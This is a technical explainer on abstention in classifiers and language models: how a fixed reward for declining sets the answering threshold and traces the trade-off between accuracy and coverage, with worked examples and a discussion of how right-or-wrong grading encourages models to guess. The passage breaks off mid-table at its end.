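# Accuracy-abstention frontiers: how the reward for abstaining sets the trade-off between accuracy and coverage

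## Answering, declining and the reward for declining

An accuracy-abstention frontier is the set of best trade-offs between accuracy and coverage, the share of questions answered, for a system that may decline to answer. A system that must answer every question has a single accuracy, but one that may decline can skip the questions it would probably get wrong, which raises its accuracy on the rest and lowers its coverage. If declining earns a fixed reward, the size of that reward determines how often the system should decline, and changing it moves the system along the frontier.

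The value of declining depends on the fallback, which is what happens when the system gives no answer. Often a person takes over. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that this can still save a good deal of labour, since the expert sees only a small number of cases. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested such an arrangement in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, using a small language model and mostly questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. A separate component scored each answer. Answers above a threshold could go out unchecked, and the rest would go to a reviewer. About 81% of the model's answers were correct overall. With the threshold at 0.5, 95% of the released answers were correct. These included 76% of all the correct answers, so roughly 65% of all answers were released.

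The fallback can also be a stronger model. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a more capable system. Another possible fallback is a plain "I don't know", which tells the user only that they need to look elsewhere.

The fallback reward, r, puts all of these on one scale. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns r, normally somewhere between the two. Suppose a human expert gets 90% of the declined questions right, and the expert's time on each question costs as much as 0.2 correct answers are worth. Then r is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An "I don't know" would usually earn less, though still more than a wrong answer that somebody acts on. Using a single r for every question is a simplification, since questions that are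 hard for the system may well be harder for the expert too.

### A hundred questions

A system might face 100 questions in four groups. Its probability of answering correctly is 0.95 on each of the first 40 questions, 0.70 on the next 30, 0.40 on the next 20 and 0.10 on the last 10. If it answers everything, it can expect 38 + 21 + 8 + 1 = 68 correct answers, an accuracy of 68%. If it declines the last two groups, it answers 70 questions and can expect 59 correct answers, or 84.3% of those it attempts.

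Each of these policies gives an operating point, a pair of coverage and selective accuracy values. The table lists the terms, with the fallback reward set to 0.5.

| Quantity | Meaning | Answers everything | Declines the last two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of questions answered | 100% | 70% |
| Abstention rate (α) | share of questions declined | 0% | 30% |
| Selective accuracy (S) | share of answered questions answered correctly | 68% | 84.3% |
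| Selective risk (1 − S) | share of answered questions answered wrongly | 32% | 15.7% |
| Fallback reward (r) | reward for declining one question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward (J) | average reward over all 100 questions | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The last row follows from J = (1 − α)S + αr. For the second policy that is 0.70 × 0.843 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.74. By declining 30 questions, the system loses 9 correct answers, avoids 21 wrong ones and earns half a point per declined question. Selective accuracy alone would be a poor target because, unlike the expected reward, it ignores declined questions. A system could reach 95% by answering one easy question and declining the other 99.

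A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so an answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average. Declining earns r. The system should therefore answer when p is greater than r and decline when p is smaller. When the two are equal, the choice makes no difference. Applying this rule to each question separately gives the highest J, because J is an average over questions and the decision on one question does not change the reward on another. With r at 0.5, the 20 questions in the third group would earn 8 points if answered and 10 if declined, while the 30 questions in the second group would earn 21 if answered and 15 if declined.

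The fallback reward r sets the answering threshold, which is the lowest probability of being correct at which an answer is still worth giving. It is not a target for accuracy. In the example, r is 0.5 but selective accuracy is 84.3%, because most of the answers have a probability of being correct well above the threshold. Raising r to 0.8 would exclude the second group as well and leave 40 answers at 95% accuracy. No policy beats either of these two operating points on both coverage and accuracy, so both lie on the frontier.

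### From character recognition to language models

The rule long predates language models. C. K. Chow published on machine recognition of characters in 1957 and returned to the subject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the best possible rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. It shows that the error rate can be computed from the rejection rate if the rejection rate is known at every threshold. In the example of the four groups, if the system stops answering 30 questions just as the threshold passes 0.70, each of those questions must have had a 0.30 chance of error, so rejecting them removes 9 expected errors. This can be calculated without grading the answers, provided that the probabilities are right.

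Chow's model uses losses where the language-model version uses rewards. In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, a physics paper on when an experimenter may discard data, Combes and Ferrie (2015) analyse the case where a correct decision has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1 and a rejection a fixed loss in between. The best strategy is to report the most probable hypothesis if its probability is at least 1 minus the rejection loss, and otherwise to reject. A rejection loss of 0.3 therefore gives an answering threshold of 0.7, as does a fallback reward of 0.7. If rejection has no loss, rejecting everything is as good as any other strategy, so praise for a system's caution should be accompanied by the loss assigned to rejection. With only two hypotheses, a rejection loss of one half or more makes rejecting pointless, because a coin toss does at least as well.

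The analysis so far assumes the probabilities are known, but a system that learns from examples has to estimate them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. They named the problem the risk-coverage trade-off and drew it as a curve, with selective risk on one axis and coverage on the other. The curve runs from answering everything with the lowest achievable error to making no errors, with whatever coverage that permits. No learning algorithm can reach the combinations beyond the curve.

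Their theorems concern the noise-free case, where at least one rule available to the learner classifies every item correctly. The learner keeps every rule that fits its training examples and answers only where all these rules agree, so it is never wrong. If the set of available rules is finite, the share of items it has to reject shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, there is no such guarantee in general. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a data distribution on which a learner must reject everything to guarantee zero error.

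Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They objected that Chow's costs are hard to set in practice, such as the cost of an autopilot disengaging relative to that of a driving error, so they let the user choose an error rate instead. Their method leaves a trained network unchanged and withholds answers whose confidence score is too low, an approach known as post-hoc selection. The score can simply be the highest probability the network assigns to any label. The method sorts a labelled sample by this score and searches for a threshold that meets the chosen error rate with high probability.

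On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network classified about 93.5% of images correctly without abstaining. With a target error rate of 1%, the method answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The method could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% there, with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage.

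*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compared three problems: minimising total loss when each rejection carries a penalty, maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. It proved that the same kind of strategy solves all three, which is to answer when the chance of error is below some threshold and decline when it is above. A user who asks for 2% error has therefore implicitly set a reward for abstaining. Items exactly at the threshold may need a random choice. For 50% coverage in the example, the system would answer all 40 of the easiest questions and a random third of the next 30.

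For language models, *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) returns to an explicit reward for abstaining and gives the accuracy-abstention frontier its name. The reward quantifies how useful the fallback is, whether that is a human expert or a more capable model. The objective is the J defined above, and the paper notes that varying the fallback reward "traces out different points on the accuracy-abstention frontier". It uses a reward rather than a limit on the overall abstention rate because its system can stop partway through writing an answer, and so must decide again at every piece of text. A limit on the overall rate gives little guidance for each of these decisions, whereas with a reward the system can compare the expected reward from continuing directly with r.

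### Calibration and ranking

Every version of the rule needs an estimate of p, but a real system has only a confidence score. This score may be a probability read off the model, the model's rating of its own answer, or the output of a separate predictor. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers, so that about 60% of the answers that score 0.6 are correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the exact condition that, for every t between 0 and 1, answers with confidence t have probability t of being correct. Ranking, which many papers call discrimination, is a separate property. A score ranks well if answers that are more likely to be correct get higher scores, whatever the actual values are.

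Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that neither calibration nor good ranking implies the other. In the example, a system could give all 100 answers a score of 0.68. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 68% of the answers are correct, but useless for choosing among them, because any threshold would release all the answers or none. Another system could score the four groups 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, which ranks them perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. With r at 0.5, it would answer every question and earn 0.68, whereas the same ranking with calibrated probabilities would earn 0.74.

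The second system is much easier to repair. Someone with a sample of graded answers can rescale its scores, mapping 0.99 to 0.95, 0.98 to 0.70 and so on. Rabanser and Papernot show that a rescaling which preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the accuracy-coverage curve, only which threshold corresponds to each point on it. Such rescaling cannot help the first system, because its scores lack the information needed to separate its answers.

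Alves and Vermeersch found something close to the first system in their experiments. They asked the language model to rate its own answers, and the ratings differed from observed accuracy by only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.22 for their trained scoring component. But the self-ratings took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, and a threshold of 0.5 let almost every answer through, with an accuracy of 82%, compared with 80% for answering everything. The trained component was much better at filtering answers, even though it was less well calibrated.

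Matching the right overall rate of abstention is even weaker evidence. In one of the comparisons by Yang and colleagues, on mathematics, a model trained on worked examples of deciding whether to solve or delegate chose to solve 82.4% of the questions itself, and it could solve 81.8%. Yet 21% of its decisions about which questions to solve and which to delegate were wrong.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats learning a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations, though in practice the first two can overlap. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. When Rabanser and Papernot applied it to image classifiers, calibration improved, but the gap between the accuracy-coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking hardly changed. Averaging five separately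 trained networks, which does reorder the answers, reduced the gap the most. Lamb and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved both calibration and ranking in language models. The two results are compatible because Lamb and colleagues measured confidence by generating several responses and grouping them by meaning, so changing the temperature changed which responses the model produced and therefore the order of the scores.

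## How one number traces the whole curve

The answering rule compares r with the probability of being correct on one question at a time. To see its effect on a whole set of questions, we can sort them from most to least likely to be answered correctly and have the system answer them in that order until it reaches coverage c. Let q(c) be the probability of being correct on the last question answered. In the four-group example, q(c) is 0.95 until coverage reaches 0.4, 0.70 until 0.7, 0.40 until 0.9, and 0.10 after that. Because the questions are sorted, q(c) never rises as coverage grows.

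Let G(c) be the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. As coverage c increases, G rises at the rate q(c), but the system loses the reward r for each additional question it answers. Since J = G(c) + (1 − c)r, the slope of J is q(c) − r. J rises while q(c) is above r and falls once q(c) is below r, so it is greatest where q(c) = r. With a few large groups, q(c) usually drops from above r to below it without equalling r, and J is then greatest at the drop.

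So r is the accuracy of the marginal answer, the last one worth giving. Selective accuracy S is G(c)/c, the average of q over all the answers given. It is never below q(c) and is usually well above it. The table lists the best policy for each range of r.

| Fallback reward r | Coverage | Accuracy of the last group answered | Selective accuracy S | Best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
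| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.744 | 0.67 + 0.1r |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.843 | 0.59 + 0.3r |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 + 0.6r |
| above 0.95 | 0 | none | undefined | r |

A user who wants answers that are 84% accurate might set r to 0.84. The system would then answer only 40 questions, at 95% accuracy, and the user would lose the 21 correct answers in the 0.70 group. Any r between 0.40 and 0.70 would have met the target. Setting r to the target accuracy always errs on the side of caution, because the system's answers are, on average, at least as accurate as its least certain one.

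Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, consider a choice between two classes, where the system rejects an item if the probability of the likelier class is below a threshold t. Their integrals for the rejection and error rates imply that each extra rejection at the threshold removes 1 − t errors on average.

They also show that the rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejections, divided by 1 − t. Every rejected item has a chance of error above 1 − t, so if the system had to answer everything, the rejected items alone would contribute at least 1 − t times the rejection rate to its error rate. The bound holds for any number of classes, and r can replace t. If a system gets 5% of questions wrong when it answers everything, and r is 0.8, the best policy declines at most 25% of them, so a system that declines 40% is declining some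 questions it should answer.

The same result can be used to find the r that an existing system implies. Davidov and colleagues choose an abstention rate and set the threshold on their estimated score to reach it. They then estimate the true probability of being correct at that threshold. That probability is the effective r, even if the score there is a different number. Someone who inherits a system with a confidence threshold could do something similar by grading the answers that scored just above it. If 60% are correct, the system is running as if the reward for abstaining were 0.6.

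### The best reward at each r

For a fixed policy, J = G + αr is a straight line in r that starts at G and has a slope equal to the abstention rate α. Always answering gives a flat line at 0.68 in the example, and always abstaining gives the diagonal J = r. The best attainable J at a given r is the height of the highest line there. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so it only bends upwards. Its slope at any r is the slope of the highest line, which is the abstention rate of the best policy. In the example, the slope goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with bends at r = 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95.

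A small improvement in the fallback therefore raises the best J by α times its size. If better reviewers raise r from 0.5 to 0.6, the best J rises from 0.74 to 0.77, because 30% of the questions go to the reviewers. A large improvement raises the best J by more than α times its size, because the system can also hand over more questions. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, J is 0.83 under the same policy and 0.86 if the system also hands over the 0.70 group.

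The best-J curve determines the frontier's operating points. Its slope at r is the abstention rate α, and S is then (J − αr)/(1 − α). At r = 0.5, that is (0.74 − 0.15)/0.70, or 0.843. The abstention rates alone determine the curve. At r = 1 the best J is 1, since abstaining on everything earns full marks, so J at any lower r is 1 minus the area under the abstention rate between that r and 1. From r = 0.5 upwards, the area is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.26, which gives J = 0.74 again. This is Chow's relation from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, expressed in rewards.

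The curve can't fall below the flat line or the diagonal, because answering every question and declining every question are both options. Davidov and colleagues plotted estimated J against estimated r for two language models on two sets of mathematics problems, and their method stayed above both lines in every case.

### Raising r never raises coverage

In the table, each step up in r lowers coverage and raises selective accuracy. Franc and Prusa (2019) recount in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* that Chow proved the error rate and the rejection rate are each monotonic in the cost of rejection. His error rate is the share of all items that the system gets wrong, so it falls whenever the system withholds more of the same answers. The rise in selective accuracy needs a separate argument, because the number of answers shrinks along with the number of errors.

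A short proof covers both coverage and selective accuracy, and it doesn't need the questions to be sorted. Rewrite the expected reward as J = r + c(S − r). For a given r, the best policy is then the one with the largest c(S − r), which is coverage times the margin of selective accuracy over r. Take two rewards, r₁ < r₂, and suppose the best policies for them have coverage c₁ and c₂ and selective accuracy S₁ and S₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own reward:

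c₁(S₁ − r₁) ≥ c₂(S₂ − r₁)

c₂(S₂ − r₂) ≥ c₁(S₁ − r₂)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (c₁ − c₂)(r₂ − r₁) ≥ 0. Since r₂ is larger than r₁, c₁ is at least c₂, so raising r never lowers the abstention rate.

For selective accuracy, suppose the system still answers something at r₂. If S₁ is at least r₂, the right-hand side of the second line isn't negative. Because c₂ is no larger than c₁, S₂ − r₂ must then be at least S₁ − r₂, so S₂ is at least S₁. If S₁ is below r₂, the proof requires that the system be allowed to abstain on everything. Doing so makes c(S − r) zero, so the best policy at r₂ can't have a negative value, and S₂ is therefore at least r₂, which is above S₁.

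The condition about always abstaining is necessary. Suppose a firm has only two systems, one that answers 90% of questions and gets half of those right, and one that answers 10% and gets 40% of those right. At r = 0.1, the first is better. At r = 0.9, both do worse than always abstaining, but if the firm has to run one of them, the second is better because it gives fewer wrong answers. Raising r therefore lowers selective accuracy from 50% to 40%.

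The proof also assumes that each policy is the best one available at its own r. If each policy can fall short of the best J by up to ε, the same addition shows only that coverage rises by at most 2ε/(r₂ − r₁) as the reward increases from r₁ to r₂. For two rewards 0.1 apart and a shortfall of up to 0.01 in each J, coverage could rise by as much as 20 percentage points when it should have fallen or stayed the same. A threshold on known probabilities is exactly optimal, but a model trained on a reward may not be. Stopping rules that act partway through an answer can also break the pattern for selective accuracy. Davidov and colleagues write that a lower r gives higher selective accuracy, though in their experiments selective accuracy rises with the abstention rate.

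### Points that no r selects

Varying r in the example gives only coverages of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. At r = 0.70, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward for the 0.70 group. The system can answer none, all or any part of the group and still earn 0.80, so r alone can't set the coverage to a value like 0.5. To reach 0.5, the system has to break the tie at random and answer a third of the group, which gives a selective accuracy of 90%.

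Franc and Prusa note that ties hardly matter when probabilities vary continuously, because almost no items are then exactly at the threshold. Ties matter more for coarse scores, such as the self-ratings in Alves and Vermeersch's experiments, where changing the threshold can change coverage only in jumps.

Other points are out of reach because they lie below the concave hull of the curve that plots G, the share of all questions answered correctly, against coverage. The hull is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve. For a given r, J is largest at the point that a straight line of slope r touches first when lowered from above. If the questions are in the right order, the slope of the curve is q(c), which never rises, so the line can touch every part of the curve. If the order is wrong, the curve can sag below the hull, and the line never touches the points there.

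Suppose a confidence score puts the 0.40 group ahead of the 0.70 group, and the user picks whichever threshold on that score gives the highest J. The thresholds now give these operating points:

| Coverage | Correct answers out of 100 questions | Selective accuracy | Values of r that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 95% | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| 60% | 46 | 76.7% | none |
| 90% | 67 | 74.4% | 0.10 to 0.58 |
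| 100% | 68 | 68% | below 0.10 |

Among these thresholds, a user who needed at least 75% accuracy and as many answers as possible would choose the 60% point, but no value of r selects it. Choosing some questions at random would serve that user better, because the score ranks harder questions ahead of easier ones among the 50 that follow the easiest 40. If the system answers the 40 easiest questions and a random 20 of the next 50, it can expect 49.6 correct answers out of 60, or 82.7%.

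Gaps also appear when only a few models are available. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, note that moving a confidence threshold gives a whole curve from a single model, while a model trained to abstain typically gives a single point. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of its answers correct, and another that answers 80%, with 90% correct. The two models have equal c(S − r) at r = 0.894. The second model is better below that value, and the first is better from there up to r = 0.99, above which declining every question is best. No value of r leads to coverage between 5% and 80%. A confidence threshold on the second model would fill in the gap, and Zhang and colleagues note that the second model might match the first model's 99% on its most confident 5% of answers.

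Retraining with other rewards for abstaining may not fill such gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward barely changed the coverage of one abstention-trained model.

A fixed reward is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that stands in for a constraint. The operations research paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* shows that multipliers work for any set of options and any function to be maximised, smooth or not. It calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution the method finds is a true solution of the constrained problem. The method may still miss some solutions, which are the points beneath the string.

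Errors in the probabilities can also put the whole curve below the best one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold then no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes separate thresholds for the classes. The marginal result suggests why this can help. Suppose a score of 0.8 means a 60% chance of being correct for one class and 90% for another. A common threshold of 0.8 accepts answers from the first class that are much worse than those it rejects from the second. Separate thresholds can equalize the true marginal accuracy of the two classes. The paper reports that its rule performed better on remote-sensing images from several sensors.

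### Three ways to set the same threshold

When losses from errors and rejections are measured in different physical units, as Franc and colleagues mention, a user may find it easier to state a minimum coverage or a maximum selective risk than to state r. The table lists the three problems and, for each, the setting that leads to the random tie-break described earlier, which has 50% coverage and 90% selective accuracy.

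| Problem | Name in Franc and colleagues | What the user sets | What the system maximises | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of rejecting | cost-based | fallback reward r | expected reward J | r = 0.70 |
| Capped abstention | bounded-abstention | minimum coverage | selective accuracy | 50% |
| Capped risk | bounded-improvement | maximum selective risk | coverage | 10% |

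The three problems agree because the best policy for a given r maximizes c(S − r), where c is coverage and S is selective accuracy. If that policy's S is above r, no policy with at least as much coverage can have higher selective accuracy, and no policy with at least as much selective accuracy can have higher coverage, since either would have a larger c(S − r). So this policy also solves the capped-abstention problem with minimum coverage c and the capped-risk problem with maximum risk 1 − S. With some sets of policies, though, a solution to a capped problem isn't the best policy for any r, as the 60% point showed. The proof by Franc and colleagues assumes that the system knows the true probabilities and may break ties at random, and it also covers losses that don't just count answers as right or wrong.

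To get the most correct answers at a required coverage, we can maximise G minus a Lagrange multiplier times c. The system then answers whenever p is above the multiplier. Since J is G − rc plus a constant, the multiplier is r. It should equal the marginal accuracy at the required coverage, which is 0.70 if the requirement is 50%.

A limit on risk constrains a ratio, wrong answers divided by all answers. Franc and Prusa turn this constraint into a sum by measuring how far each question's chance of error is above or below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%. Each of the 40 easiest questions has a 5% chance of error, which leaves 0.05 of an error to spare, so together they leave 2 errors. Each question in the 0.70 group has a 30% chance of error and uses up 0.20 of an error. The model can therefore answer 10 of those questions, which brings coverage to 50%.

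The threshold on the chance of error here is 0.30, although the limit on the average is 0.10. Franc and colleagues write the threshold as the limit plus a nonnegative number b, here 0.20. They find b by taking questions in order of increasing risk and finding the largest set whose average risk stays within the limit. The multiplier on the average-risk constraint is 1/b, or 5, because each extra error the user tolerates allows 5 more answers from the 0.70 group. The equivalent fallback reward is 1 minus the limit minus b, which is again 0.70.

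Franc and Prusa also point out that the system can break ties arbitrarily with a fixed reward, but not with a limit on risk. The choice matters under a limit because answering the whole 0.70 group would give a selective risk of 15.7%, and answering none of it would leave coverage at 40%.

The three problems are equivalent only for a known mix of questions. Suppose three users have each arrived at 70% coverage and 84.3% selective accuracy, one by setting r = 0.5, one by requiring 70% coverage and one by limiting selective risk to 15.7%. Then a harder batch of 100 questions arrives, with 10 in the 0.95 group and 30 in each of the others. If each system knows the new probabilities and applies its user's setting, the results are:

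| What the user fixed | Coverage | Selective accuracy | J at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 40% | 76.3% | 0.605 |
| Coverage of at least 70% | 70% | 60.7% | 0.575 |
| Selective risk of at most 15.7% | 17.5% | 84.3% | 0.56 |

The coverage requirement now forces the system to give answers with only a 40% chance of being correct. The limit on risk makes it decline most of the 0.70 group, even though those answers are worth more than declining if r is 0.5. A coverage requirement still makes sense if reviewers can handle only 30 questions per batch and the rest can't wait. The value of passing another question to reviewers then depends on how many others are in the queue, which a fixed r doesn't account for.

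The settings also need different information. With a fixed r, the threshold is r whatever the mix of questions, but the system needs probabilities that are accurate near r. For the two caps, a score that ranks the questions correctly is enough. The user can find the threshold from a sample of graded answers, but the sample must come from the same mix of questions the system will face, or the threshold will miss the cap.

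## How the fallback reward relates to penalties on errors and on abstaining

Many scoring schemes have no explicit reward for abstaining but still imply a value of r. For example, an exam may deduct points for wrong answers, a firm may measure mistakes and reviewers' time in dollars, and Chow's model assigns a loss to each rejection.

Suppose a correct answer pays C, a wrong answer pays W and an abstention pays A, with C greater than W. An answer with probability p of being correct then pays W + p(C − W) on average. Answering is better than abstaining when

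p > (A − W)/(C − W)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It is the difference in payoff between abstaining and making an error, divided by the difference between answering correctly and making an error. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and r for abstaining, the threshold equals r.

Adding the same amount to all three payoffs leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying all three by a positive number multiplies both differences by that number, which cancels in their ratio. So the decision depends on the payoffs only through one number, r. Subtracting W from every payoff and dividing by C − W makes the payoff for abstaining equal to r.

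Suppose a correct automated reply is worth $4 to a firm, a wrong one costs it $6, and referring a question to a reviewer costs $1. The threshold is (−1 + 6)/(4 + 6), or 0.5. In the four-group example, referring the last two groups gives 59 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 30 referrals, for a total of 236 − 66 − 30 = $140, or $1.40 per question. Converting J to dollars gives the same figure, since 10 × 0.74 − 6 = 1.40.

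The table converts five common schemes and shows how to set each one to a threshold of 0.75.

| Payoffs (correct, wrong, abstain) | Answering threshold | Setting for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, r | r | r = 0.75 |
| 1, −λ, 0 | λ/(1 + λ) | λ = 3 |
| 1, −1, a | (1 + a)/2 | a = 0.5 |
| 1 − τ, −τ, 0 | τ | τ = 0.75 |
| 0, −1, −d (Chow's losses as negative payoffs) | 1 − d | d = 0.25 |

Raising the error penalty λ moves the threshold less as λ grows. Going from 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 0 to 0.5, while going from 9 to 10 moves it only from 0.90 to 0.91. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* avoids this by using the payoffs in the fourth row, where an answer earns p − τ on average. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

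*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The same value can imply different thresholds depending on what a paper's symbol means. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses λ for the cost of abstaining, so a λ of 0.2 also gives a threshold of 0.8. An error penalty of 0.2 would give a threshold of 0.17.

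Rescaling is harmless only if it is the same for every score in a comparison. Suppose system X's J is 0.05 higher than system Y's at r = 0.5 and 0.02 lower at r = 0.9, so X is ahead by 0.015 on average. Converting to the error-penalty scale divides each gap by 1 − r, which puts X 0.10 ahead at r = 0.5 and 0.20 behind at r = 0.9. Y is now ahead by 0.05 on average, although neither system's answers have changed.

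The invariance also depends on the decision-maker maximising the average payoff. Training algorithms can respond to the size of the payoffs, and a language model may respond differently to equivalent payoffs stated in its prompt.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A and W are then equal, so the threshold is 0 and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is why models still produce hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, after training meant to reduce them.

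Their formal result is that abstaining is never the best response for a test-taker who knows the grading is right-or-wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. The set of plausible responses is finite and at least one of them is correct, so at least one has a positive chance of being correct, and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

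Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its guidelines, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors scores 5 or 6. An "I don't know" might therefore score lower than a hallucination, which would make the threshold negative.

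A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini's error rate is 56 percentage points lower and its accuracy only 4.6 points lower, so GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.08 of the credit for a correct answer. With a fallback reward r for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, o4-mini scores higher only if r is below about 0.08.

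A training experiment in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It compared two rewards for training language models on factual questions. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for both errors and abstentions, so errors were not penalized relative to abstentions and the threshold was 0. The second gave abstentions 0 instead, which raised the threshold to 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the CRAG benchmark, where the model could consult retrieved documents.

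| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Changing this one payoff halved errors and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. This is good evidence that training with right-or-wrong rewards suppresses abstention. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks cause hallucinations in released models, because that also depends on how closely developers follow benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use the scores to guide their choices of data, methods and models throughout development, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains often and loses accuracy by doing so.

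They propose adding an instruction to existing benchmark questions. Under this instruction, the model should answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and is told that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With λ = t/(1 − t), the second row of the conversion table gives a threshold of t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of 0.67, and the 2026 paper has the correct value.

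The 2025 paper gives two reasons for stating the target. If graders keep the penalty hidden, only a model that is always correct can be best at every penalty. Developers would also struggle to agree on the right penalty, since the harm from a mistake depends on the user and the task. A stated target allows objective grading even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues mostly stated the equivalent reward for abstaining, because they consider "abstaining earns 75% credit" easier to understand than a penalty of 3.

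### What an abstention costs

The formula J = (1 − α)S + αr can be rearranged as

J = S − α(S − r)

For the best policy at r = 0.5 in the four-group example, this gives 0.843 − 0.3 × 0.343 = 0.74. Davidov and colleagues use this form to explain their objective. They describe S − r, the average reward for an answer minus the reward for abstaining, as an "abstention penalty".

However, the questions a good policy declines are much harder than the average question it answers. In the example, answering the declined questions would have earned only 0.30 each, while declining them earned 0.50 each. So the formula subtracts 0.343 for each abstention even though each one improved the result by 0.20.

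The table gives the values of four easily confused quantities at two fallback rewards, both of which lead to 70% coverage. At r = 0.5, r and 1 − r happen to be equal.

| Quantity | What it measures | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.6 | Depends on the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | reward for abstaining, and the answering threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | no |
| 1 − r | how much less an abstention earns than a correct answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | no |
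| S − r | how much less an abstention earns than an average answer | 0.343 | 0.243 | yes |
| q − r | how much less an abstention earns than the marginal answer | 0.20 for the last group answered, −0.10 for the next | 0.10 for the last group answered, −0.20 for the next | yes |

Whether the system should answer more or fewer questions depends only on the marginal gap, q − r, because the best policy stops answering once q falls to r or below.

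The fixed penalty for abstaining is 1 − r, which is Chow's rejection cost. If E is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, then J = 1 − E − α(1 − r). In the example, that is 1 − 0.11 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.74. The penalty can stay fixed because E and α are both shares of all the questions. S is a share of only the answered questions, so a penalty used with S has to change whenever the policy changes.

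### Treating the average cost as a fixed fee

Suppose an engineer measures S − r on the best policy at r = 0.5, gets 0.343, and then tunes the system to maximise S − 0.343α. The engineer would find these values:

| Abstention rate α | S | S − 0.343α | True J at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.744 | 0.710 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.843 | 0.740 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0.950 | 0.744 | 0.68 |

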